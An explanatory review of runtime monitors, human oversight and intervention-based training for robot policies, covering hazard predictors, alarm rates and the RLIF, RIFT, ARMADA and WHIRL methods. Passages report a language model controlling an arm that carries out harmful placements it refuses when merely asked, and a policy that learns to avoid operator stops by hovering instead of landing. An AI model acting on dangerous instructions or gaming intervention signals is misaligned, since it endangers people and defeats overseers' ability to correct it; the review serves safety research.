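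In terms of the five steps, the machine has to help with noticing, and the supervisor decides whether to stop it. The requirement would suit a mobile warehouse robot but doesn't cover an arm bolted to a bench. If a machine is designed to evolve, the regulation also requires its manufacturer to consider how its behaviour may foreseeably change after sale. This matters for a policy that keeps learning, because an assessment of its first version may not hold for later ones.

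Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. This oversight is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so damage to a gripper alone falls outside its purpose.

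The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, had entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety laws. Whether Article 14 applies directly to a robot or the duties come from machinery law depends on how the amended act treats machinery, so manufacturers should check this before relying on the original 2024 text.

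## Can software recognise the risk before the operator does?

Software that helps assess risk has to detect a danger early enough for a person or machine to act on it. Fixed force and workspace limits respond to what the arm is already doing. Runtime monitors are programs that watch a learned policy during operation and raise an alarm, stop the robot or ask for help. They can also try to predict what the robot will do next. In simulation and in two small tests on real robots, such monitors prevented more than half of the hazards. The tests compared them with other software rather than with an attentive person, so they don't show directly whether the software or the person would detect a danger first. They do show how far ahead the monitors can predict and how often they are wrong.

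### Reading the policy's own signals

One simple check for risk is to alter the current camera image slightly several times and measure how much the policy's proposed actions differ. If a barely visible change would send the gripper somewhere else, the policy is presumably uncertain. This check requires no examples of failures, but it can't detect an error when the policy proposes the same wrong action each time.

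*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested this check on a simulated robot running OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%, with 100 attempts in each condition. The paper used AUROC to measure whether disagreement between actions was higher in the last 15 steps before a failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step from just before a failure scores higher than a randomly chosen earlier step. The disagreement check scored 0.496, about the same as guessing, which gives 0.5.

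Mahato and Ren had more success with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. It scored 0.972 at picking out steps shortly before a failure. But its training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting positions, so the researchers don't claim it can predict failures in new situations. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the score fell to 0.689. The probe is meant to detect task failures, including timeouts and wrong objects, and many of these would damage nothing.

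A high score for ranking steps doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. When the camera image was undisturbed, the probe averaged 3.32 warnings per episode. At that rate, an operator with ten robots would receive about 33 warnings each time all ten attempted a task. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because the robot failed 43 of its 100 undisturbed attempts in the main test. But Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold on the same runs in which they counted the warnings, so the rate could be higher in new runs.

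### Predicting the outcome of a movement

Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, check each movement before the robot makes it. Their policy is a world-action model, which generates images of the near future as well as actions. Each decision has four steps:

1. The policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands.
2. Its video component generates a coarse image of the scene as it would look after those commands.
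3. A separate classifier, Safe-Guard, takes in the current and predicted images, the robot's state and the commands. It assigns a risk between 0 and 1 to each command and to the chunk as a whole, and the highest of these becomes the chunk's score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the robot carries out the chunk or the first part of it. Otherwise the robot backs up a short way and the policy proposes a new chunk.

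In simulation, three rejections in a row stop the robot. The separate score for the whole chunk of commands helps with hazards that no single command reveals, such as an object gradually slipping out of the gripper.

To train Safe-Guard, the researchers took successful demonstrations and spoiled the next movement, for example by aiming the gripper into the table or loosening its grip while it carried something. They then let the robot carry out the spoiled movement and labelled it hazardous only if a collision, drop or similar event followed. A missed grasp alone didn't count. This produced 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them hazardous.

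Shan and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials of four tasks, including stacking blocks and hanging up mugs. Safe-Guard cut the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. Some of that reduction could come from rejecting movements at all, since a robot that backs up often has fewer chances to hit anything. To check this, the researchers made other monitors reject the same share of chunks. A version of Safe-Guard without the predicted image left hazards in 16.8% of trials. In a smaller test, rejecting chunks at random at the same rate reduced the number of hazardous trials by only about a tenth.

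Safe-Guard's advantage was greatest for drops. It cut the number of trials in which an object fell or slipped from 56 to 25. Software that checked for collisions using the exact geometry of the scene cut that number only to 49, although it cut the number of trials with an unwanted contact from 52 to 11. Software can use geometry to predict that an arm will hit a table, but not that a mug will slide off its hook.

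Safe-Guard does worse on tasks it hasn't seen. Its balanced accuracy was 92.1% on new examples of familiar tasks but 75.9% on four unfamiliar ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards it detects and the share of safe movements it accepts. On unfamiliar tasks, it still reduced the share of simulated trials with hazards from 29.8% to 17.3%.

The real-robot test used a UR7e arm and three staged hazard scenarios, each with 20 arrangements of objects. After the researchers adapted Safe-Guard with 258 human-checked examples, hazards fell from 43 of 60 runs to 6. With a rival type of monitor, hazards occurred in 11 runs, but the difference could easily be chance. Safe-Guard also raised false alarms in 3 of 60 runs without obstacles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The researchers arranged the scenes to provoke hazards, so the result doesn't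 show how many Safe-Guard would prevent in ordinary work.

Safe-Guard checks a chunk of actions in 32 milliseconds and predicts about a second ahead. A one-second warning would come too late for an operator who reacts slowly, so the software has to reject the movement itself.

### Estimating how soon a hazard will occur

SafeLoop, the system that Lou and colleagues built, doesn't generate an image of the future. Its predictor uses three recent camera views, the joint positions, the instruction and the proposed action to estimate four numbers. For hazards to the robot's body and for hazards to objects, it gives the probability of a hazard within a fixed number of steps and the time remaining. The time is

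Δ = min(t* − t, τ) / τ

where t is the current step, t* is the step at which the next hazard would occur and τ is the number of steps the predictor looks ahead. If τ is 40 and a collision is 10 steps away, Δ is 0.25. A value of 1 means that no hazard is in view.

About once a second, a small network uses these estimates to determine whether the robot should continue, record its current position as a safe one, or return to a recorded position. To return, it selects the recorded position with the lowest predicted risk and plans a collision-free path. The policy then tries again from there and may produce a different movement.

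In simulation with the OpenVLA-OFT policy, SafeLoop reduced hazards to the robot's body from 22.9% of runs to 5.7%, while task success stayed at about 68%. With the stronger π0.5, these hazards fell by more than half, to 3.6%. Lou and colleagues also compared SafeLoop with SAFE, a detector that reads the policy's internal signals, as Mahato and Ren's probe does. When SAFE's alarms made the robot back up, hazards to the body were slightly rarer than with SafeLoop (4.4% against 5.2%), but hazards to objects were more common (9.9% against 6.8%). SAFE's risk score often rose only after the robot had dropped the object.

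SafeLoop also worked on two physical Piper arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer. Across the three tasks, with 25 runs each, hazards fell by about 78% on average and task success stayed about the same. The researchers had to retrain the predictor with labelled images from the real robot, but the network that chooses the response transferred unchanged from simulation. A laboratory protecting a new kind of glassware would probably need new examples too.

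### A second model as supervisor

General models that understand images and text can supervise a policy without any training on hazards. RoboHarness-Zero, the system in *Body and Soul*, has GPT-6 Astra watch a VLA policy that controls the robot by default. About every eight seconds of simulated motion, Astra examines the camera images and judges whether the current step is progressing, for example whether the gripper has moved at least 2 centimetres closer to its target. After six seconds or more without progress, Astra reviews the task and may reword the instruction. After two failed physical attempts, such as missed grasps, it can take over by writing short programs that move the arm, then return control to the policy. It can take over sooner if the robot drops something or moves unsafely.

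Supervision raised the policy's success rate from 57.5% to 70.5% on 200 simulated kitchen scenes. The robot succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes where the policy had failed on its own, but failed in 11 of the 115 where the policy had succeeded. Astra had taken over in nine of those 11, so the takeovers may have caused some of the failures, though Astra usually took over only when the robot was already in trouble.

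These results measure success rather than damage, but a supervisor that checks targets could help protect equipment. In one run without supervision, the robot turned the wrong burner knob on a stove, a smooth movement that would trigger no force limit. The supervisor is less likely to prevent collisions, because an arm moving at only 10 centimetres per second covers 80 centimetres between checks.

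A similar design failed to help in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 100 simulated household tasks. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, watch footage from three cameras at one frame per second each. Every ten seconds, Sol reviewed the last 30 seconds of footage. If the robot kept failing a grasp or fell over, Sol wrote recovery instructions and Astra took control for up to 900 actions, or about 30 seconds. Astra could take over at most three times per attempt.

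The team found no gain that it could attribute to these interventions and left the system out of its entry. On one task, two supervised runs averaged 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but Astra never acted in one of them. Giving Sol notes on the policy's past failures didn't help either. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, the system scored zero in all eight scenes, as did the policy alone. Larchenko and colleagues point out that after each recovery, control returned to a policy that couldn't perform the precise step. However, they could have missed a modest benefit because they did so few runs.

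### How many alarms are right?

Dangerous movements are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 actions, of which 1%, or ten, are hazardous. A monitor catches 90% of the hazards and wrongly flags 5% of the safe actions. It therefore raises nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. In general, the share of correct alarms is

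c = h × s / (h × s + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of actions that are hazardous, s is the share of hazards the monitor catches and f is the share of safe actions it flags. For half the alarms to be right in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

The numbers in the example are close to those of a real monitor. When Shan and colleagues replayed every chunk from their simulated trials, Safe-Guard had rejected 82.0% of the hazardous ones and 5.3% of the safe ones. If 1% of chunks were hazardous, about 14% of its alarms would be right.

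As the policy improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. If only one action in 1,000 is hazardous, fewer than 2% of the alarms from the monitor in the example are correct, even though the monitor works as well as before. An operator who has checked 50 alarms in a row and found nothing may well ignore the next one.

The number of false alarms a laboratory can accept depends on how much operator or robot time each one takes. If 1,000 chunks last half a second each, the robot moves for a little over eight minutes. Calling the operator to all 59 alarms, at five seconds each, would take almost five minutes of the operator's time. If the robot instead backed up automatically for one second after each alarm, it would lose about a minute without anyone having to look.

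Requiring two alarms in a row would help if the monitor's errors were independent, but two images half a second apart look much alike, so the monitor will often make the same mistake twice. With independent errors, it would flag only 0.25% of safe actions and still catch 81% of hazards, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be correct. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the intervention by half a second, during which the arm could hit something.

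### What should follow an alarm?

A robot that stops whenever software predicts a hazard will rarely finish its task. When Lou and colleagues made the robot do this, it completed almost no tasks. A laboratory might accept that for a single run with valuable glassware, but not for a robot that has to work all day.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, compared several responses in simulation, using π0.5 on four tasks. A monitor or a timer triggered each response. The learned corrector, a small network trained on successful rescues, took over the arm for 40 steps. The scripted retreat spent 40 steps moving the arm back towards its joint positions from 120 steps earlier. The table shows the results for the one task that clearly benefited, hitting a block with a hammer.

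| Response | Trigger | Change in success rate | Paired attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the arm | Monitor | Less than 2 points | 324 |
| Make a fixed movement, whatever the scene | Monitor | Less than 2 points | 324 |
| Learned corrector | Monitor | +13.5 points | 972 |
| Scripted retreat | Monitor | +14.9 points | 972 |
| Scripted retreat | Timer | +15.3 points | 972 |

Pausing barely changed success. A simple retreat did about as well as the learned corrector, even when a timer triggered the retreat. Sheng and colleagues found no difference between the retreat and the corrector but don't claim equivalence, because some of their confidence intervals allow a gap of more than 5 percentage points. A more elaborate planner with access to the simulator's exact data lowered success by about 15 points, though the team hadn't saved the paired results needed to calculate a confidence interval.

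Some apparent rescues would have happened anyway. Because the policy's output is partly random, 43.2% of the failed hammer attempts succeeded when the researchers simply ran them again without any intervention. With the learned corrector, the figure was 63.5%. The net effect also depends on how many good attempts the response spoils:

net change = ρ × (1 − b) − β × b

Here b is the policy's success rate on its own, ρ is the share of its failures that succeed with the response, and β is the share of its successes that fail with it. For the hammer task, these were 54.0%, 63.5% and 29.1%, giving the gain of 13.5 points. A plain rerun turned 36.8% of the successes into failures, so its net effect was zero.

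On the other three tasks, neither the corrector nor the retreat produced a detectable gain. When the task was to place one object to the left of another, the retreat seemed to turn more successes into failures than a plain rerun did. If a robot already succeeds at most of its attempts, a response that interrupts too many good ones can lower the overall success rate.

The study measured task success, not damage, so it doesn't rule out pausing as a way to protect equipment. A pause that stops an arm before it hits a glass rack is useful even if the task then fails. The timer would trigger far too late to prevent damage. On the hammer task it triggered after 148 steps, by which time at least three-quarters of the successful training runs had finished.

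Sheng and colleagues warn that on real hardware, a badly timed retreat could itself cause a collision. Their script moves each joint straight back towards its earlier angle, so an arm that has gone around a bottle may hit it on the way back. SafeLoop checks the return path for obstacles, which makes it a better example to follow for real equipment. A sensible sequence would be to halt before contact if holding still is harmless, back up along a checked path, let the policy try once or twice more, and then call the operator.

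Software also needs evidence that another attempt is likely to go better. In a separate examination of RoboHarness-Zero's runs under GPT-6.1 Sol, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a skill still didn't reach their goal after the supervisor intervened. *Body and Soul* also cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a policy's failures early but found that none of four responses reliably improved its success.

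### Models that recognise a hazard and carry on

A language model may be able to identify an action as dangerous and still carry it out. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small physical arm and tested three harmful instructions in five trials each: to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter and unlabelled tablets in a children's snack bowl. Astra never refused. It attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. In the other 11, it stopped because it had trouble handling the object, and did not mention the danger.

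Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful tasks, naming the harm each time, and accepted all 15 harmless versions, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. While controlling the robot, Astra mentioned the harm in only three of 464 calls. In one, it noted that it should consider the dosage before proceeding, but it did not do so.

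The control software's instructions may explain part of the difference. They directed Astra to work towards the user's goal and allowed it to give up only on goals it couldn't achieve, so nothing prompted it to check whether it should pursue a goal. Grover didn't test this explanation by changing the instructions. A reminder to act safely might have reduced the difference.

With 15 trials, the true refusal rate while acting could be as high as 20%. In RoboHarm, a larger test that Grover cites, Astra refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions.

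Asking the question before the robot moves takes little effort and could prevent some harmful tasks from starting. But Grover used recorded images rather than a running system, and a check made before the task starts wouldn't catch a hazard that arises halfway through. The harm in all three tasks was to children or a cat, so the results don't show whether Astra would also decline to put a power bank on a cooktop. Most damage to equipment comes from harmless instructions that the robot carries out badly. In Shan and colleagues' tests, Astra reached only 72.5% balanced accuracy at judging whether a specific movement would cause a hazard, even when asked directly, though it did not receive the predicted images that Safe-Guard used.

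Models don't reliably ask a person for help either. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 23 simulated task configurations. Ten contain a hazard that the robot can deal with, such as a power strip to move before watering a plant. Five have goals that are dangerous in themselves, and eight contain no hazard. The model has to identify the type of hazard and plan the robot's actions, which in some settings include a request for human help.

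In one task involving cutting near a person, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, correctly identified the hazard in all 100 episodes. It never asked for help, and every episode ended in an unsafe state. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that correctly describing a danger is no evidence that a model will act on it.

Some models used the help command repeatedly and still failed, presumably because the simulated helper dealt with the hazard but not with a bad grasp. Adding the command to the available actions also changed the results of a model that never used it. To find out whether help works, researchers therefore have to look at the episodes in which a model used the command.

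The benchmark's main safety score depends on the state at the end of an episode, so it can fail to reflect earlier damage to equipment. A robot that waters the plant before moving the power strip could be scored as safe, although the strip may already be wet.

Ordinary software could pause the robot and call the operator whenever the model identifies a hazard, so the designer wouldn't have to rely on the model to request help. This rule would have called the operator in all 100 of GPT-4o mini's cutting episodes. It would also call the operator when the model identifies a hazard that isn't there, so a laboratory should first measure how often that happens in scenes without hazards.

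## Do interventions teach the policy to need fewer of them?

Robots that train on their operators' interventions often need less help afterwards. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to pull open a drawer with its operator in control less than 2% of the time. But a policy can learn to avoid interventions without becoming safer, depending on what information the operator's actions provide.

### What a stop leaves out

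Suppose an arm is lowering a tube into a rack at a slant and the operator presses stop. The log contains the camera images, the arm's movement and the operator's stop. It doesn't show whether the arm should have straightened the tube, backed away or chosen another hole. If the operator takes over and straightens the tube, the log also contains a movement for the policy to copy.

The policy therefore learns more from a takeover than from a stop, provided the operator steers well. To stop the robot, the operator only has to judge that something is wrong. In *Q-OIL*, many takeovers left the robot no better off.

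Saunders, Sastry and colleagues used such judgments in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched a program learn to play Atari video games and blocked any action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe in that game. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. It prevented all of the simpler catastrophes but only some of the more complex ones, because the program found situations that the classifier misjudged. Later methods such as RLIF (Luo and colleagues, 2024) train the policy itself to avoid interventions by treating each one as a penalty.

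In the older DAgger method, an expert labels the right action for situations the policy gets into. In HG-DAgger, published by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues in 2019, the expert instead watches the robot, takes control when necessary and then hands it back. The policy trains on what the expert did while in control.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that this approach ignores the information in the expert's decision to step in. A policy may therefore learn to correct its mistakes without learning to avoid them. With the slanted tube, it could learn to free a wedged tube quickly but still wedge the next one, and the glass may crack before the policy frees it.

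In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) combined takeovers with ordinary demonstrations. In tests on simulated drones, the combination needed less data than standard supervised learning. His proposed training cycle reduces the person's involvement as the policy improves.

### The lander that stays in the air

Pronovost and colleagues show how a policy can avoid stops without doing its job. In their example, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad, and software playing the operator stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid stops by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away.

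How much this matters depends on which movements the operator stops. If the operator stops every departure from the ideal movement, only the right policy avoids all stops, but many policies can avoid a single bad movement, and most of them may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues measure this ambiguity as the largest difference in task performance between policies that cause the fewest possible stops.

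Their method, RIFT, resolves the ambiguity by using the policy the robot had before the stops began, typically one trained on demonstrations. In simplified form, it looks for the policy with the highest score

J = −S − ω × D

where S is the expected number of stops, D measures how far the new policy departs from the earlier one, and ω is a small weight. (The full version also gives less weight to later steps.)

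Suppose the earlier policy, when near the pad, descends 80% of the time and holds its height 20% of the time. For a policy that always makes the same choice, D grows at each step by −ln q, where q is the probability that the earlier policy would have made that choice. Over 100 steps, D reaches about 22 if the policy always descends and about 161 if it always hovers. With ω at 0.001, the penalty is 0.02 for descending gently, 0.16 for hovering and 1 for a single stop. Landing gently scores best because the earlier policy already descended most of the time.

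The table shows how often the craft landed successfully after training with different kinds of imperfect stops. In the tests themselves, nobody stopped it.

| Stops during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Missed at 80% of the steps that called for one | 31% | 99% |
| Missed at 99% of those steps | 20% | 95% |
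| Needless stop in 90% of good attempts | 67% | 91% |
| Needless stop in 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, so small differences within its column mean little. RIFT still worked well when stops were late or missed. If the operator misses 80% of stops, the average penalty for a bad movement falls from 1 to 0.2, which is still enough to discourage it. Needless stops do more harm because each one ends the attempt, so the policy gets less experience of what comes later.

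How the software records a stop also matters. If it records the stop as the end of the task, the policy loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. In one test that removed the penalty for stops but recorded them this way, the policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT instead records a stop as an interruption and estimates what would have followed.

RIFT needs an earlier policy that contains useful information about the task. It hardly improved a policy that was trained only to avoid stops and succeeded nearly half the time. All the experiments used simulated operators, so they don't show how well RIFT would learn from people.

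A policy can have a low intervention rate and still be unsafe. When the simulated operator judged only the craft's horizontal motion, and no training stop covered hitting the ground, RIFT learned to avoid stops but crashed on some landings.

### Fewer calls for help

*ARMADA* tested learning from takeovers on a real robot arm in four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. The baseline was Sirius, the method from *Robot Learning on the Job*. Sirius requires a person to watch all the time and gives the person's corrections extra weight in training.

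In the newer system, software compares the robot's progress with recorded demonstrations and calls a person if the two differ too much. The robot moves back to an earlier position while the person restores the scene. The person's correction then starts from a situation the policy is likely to meet again, such as an upright mug rather than one lying on its side.

Each policy started with 50 demonstrations per task and went through three rounds of testing, with retraining after the first and second. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Success rose by 25.9 points, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The paper doesn't report how many operators took part.

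The newer system has one advantage in this comparison: its intervention rate started higher, because moving back and restoring the scene requires extra help, so it had further to fall. The "greater than 2× reduction" in the intervention rate described in the paper's abstract compares the sizes of the two systems' drops, and does not mean that the rate more than halved.

Software also decided when to ask for help, and the researchers reset its alarm threshold in each round using the policy's successful attempts. The intervention rate can therefore change because the alarm changed, as well as because the robot did. In a comparison of failure detectors, this alarm missed about 22% of failed attempts at hanging the mug. In normal use, the software would presumably not have asked for help during those attempts, so they would not have raised the intervention rate.

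After retraining, the policy still misjudged how the mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. More corrections may not fix these errors, because a policy can't learn to respond to a difference it doesn't detect.

As a policy improves, it also gets fewer corrections to learn from. When the researchers ran three towel-folding robots at once, they collected more than twice as much human intervention in the same time as with one robot, which they counted as an advantage. It would be a disadvantage for a laboratory that wanted to reduce its staff rather than collect more training data.

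### From corrections to the robots' own experience

*Learning from Fleet Experience* first trained policies with a version of HG-DAgger that collects takeovers from many robots. The researchers used only stretches in which a person had supplied every action for about a second. They also dropped the first moments of each takeover, when people tend to hesitate or move abruptly.

The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. The researchers tested each policy 120 times per task on two robots that had contributed no training data. Training on takeovers raised average success to 81.0%, from 36.3% with demonstrations alone.

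More takeovers didn't always improve the policy. With data from one robot, success on the three harder tasks sometimes fell below the starting level. The researchers suspect the policy had adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Adding robots helped at first, but then the gains levelled off on two tasks and success declined on the stool task. Limited human attention is one possible reason.

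In the second stage, operators stopped supplying corrections. They labelled each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and monitored safety, while the policy learned from the robots' own successful movements. The software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before each failure, searched the successful attempts for similar moments and trained the policy more heavily on them.

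This raised average success to 97.3%. Two other methods, RLT and RECAP, continued to use human corrections and scored about 12 points lower. RLT learned on a single robot, while RECAP used data from many. With 16 robots packing phones, success was 86.7% with the search and 64.2% without it. Only the phone-packing task used all 96 robots, and its success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The other tasks used at most 16 or 32.

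These results are strong evidence that a policy can keep improving without new corrections, but weak evidence about damage. The second stage had no corrective takeovers because the procedure excluded them, so their absence doesn't show how often someone would have wanted to step in.

In the stool task, poking the table at any point counted as a failure. The final policy failed 8 of 120 attempts, so if the judges noticed every poke, it poked the table in at most 8. The policy had failed 22 attempts before the second stage, but dropped screws and missed grasps also counted as failures, so pokes may not have become rarer.

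The 96-robot run lasted about seven hours, excluding a lunch break. Six robots had nine hardware faults between them, in parts such as joints, batteries and sensors. The paper doesn't link the faults to particular movements, so they could have been ordinary wear.

### Predicting the next takeover

A policy can also learn from the timing of takeovers. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, a system for a Franka arm with a robot hand that has 16 movable joints. The operator presses a foot pedal to take over, then steers the arm with a hand controller and the fingers with a glove. The pedal's position shows whether each time step was under human or automatic control, and the system labels it accordingly.

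WHIRL trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen one step ahead. One of its predictions is the probability that the operator will take over. During training, the policy receives an extra score for each movement it considers:

U = r − d − 0.4p − u

Here r is the predicted reward, d is the probability that the attempt ends, p is the probability of a takeover, and u measures the model's uncertainty. A movement that raises the chance of a takeover from 10% to 60% therefore loses 0.2 points. Since operators usually step in before a failure, the penalty on p can discourage a bad movement earlier than a prediction of the failure itself would.

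WHIRL was tested on five tasks: picking up a cube, picking up a LEGO piece, moving an object to a target, pulling a drawer open, and a longer task of opening the drawer, putting something in and closing it. One operator supervised all the training. The main baseline also learned from takeovers but had no world model. Two other baselines used no takeovers. One copied demonstrations, and the other improved on them by trial and error.

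WHIRL reduced operator control the most in the drawer task. Over the last five training attempts, the operator controlled 1.8% of the time steps with WHIRL and 11.3% with the main baseline. On the three picking and placing tasks, both methods eventually needed no takeovers, but WHIRL reached that point sooner. When the researchers removed p from the score, training took longer to reach a low intervention rate on both tasks they checked.

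Yin and colleagues then disabled the pedal and kept the operator present only for emergency stops. WHIRL succeeded in 85 to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, and beat the main baseline by 15 to 30 points on each task. Drops and movements outside the workspace counted as failures. Testing without takeovers matters because a policy could need few of them in training only because the operator had become lenient.

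The evidence is limited because each method had only one training run per task and the operator knew which method was running. In the drawer task, WHIRL succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the baseline in 15, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Do fewer interventions mean less risk?

An operator's standards can change while the policy trains. Suppose an arm scrapes a rack ten times a day and the operator stops it every time. After a month without damage, the operator lets eight of the ten scrapes pass. Interventions have fallen by 80%, but the arm scrapes the rack as often as before. If the policy trains on logs from this later period, it also learns that most scrapes are acceptable.

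People do relax in this way over a short period, as participants in the wine-glass experiment did after watching the robot handle sturdier objects. They could come to place the same trust in a robot that scrapes a rack without breaking anything, even though that trust would be unwarranted.

RIFT got good results even when its simulated operator missed stops, but the misses were random, so every kind of bad movement still led to some stops. Those results don't show what happens with a tolerant operator, who may overlook the same scrape every time. The policy would then receive no penalty for it.

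To keep takeovers consistent, Yin and colleagues had their operator step in only if the hand was about to leave its workspace or had dropped or lost its grip on the object. This rule makes the two methods easier to compare but limits what the policy can learn. A hand that pulled too hard on a jammed drawer inside the workspace would not have met either condition, so the takeover predictor would have had no example of that hazard, however accurately it predicted the operator.

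Having one operator causes a similar problem. That person's pedal presses reflect both real danger and personal habits, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they might have to recalibrate the system for a more or less cautious operator. If someone nervous about the wrist camera always steps in when it comes near the table, the policy will learn to protect the camera but may learn nothing about the drawer handle that a second operator would have worried about.

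Rare damage may never appear in the data. In *ARMADA*, robots attempted each task at most 120 times before the last retraining. If a policy breaks something once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one breakage in 120 attempts is about 11%. The retrained policy could therefore need much less help but still be just as likely to break something.

A large fleet would have more of these events. At the same rate, the 9,834 attempts that the 96 robots completed would include about ten. The labels would determine whether the policy learned from them. If a robot cracked a phone case and still packed it correctly, the operator might label the attempt a success, and the movement that cracked the case would become one of the examples the policy copies.

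To test for these problems, a laboratory could run the old and new versions of the policy on the same scenes after each retraining, with cheap or padded objects and no takeovers, keeping an emergency stop for real danger. Someone who hadn't supervised the training and didn't know which version was running would then count collisions, drops and jams from video and force records.
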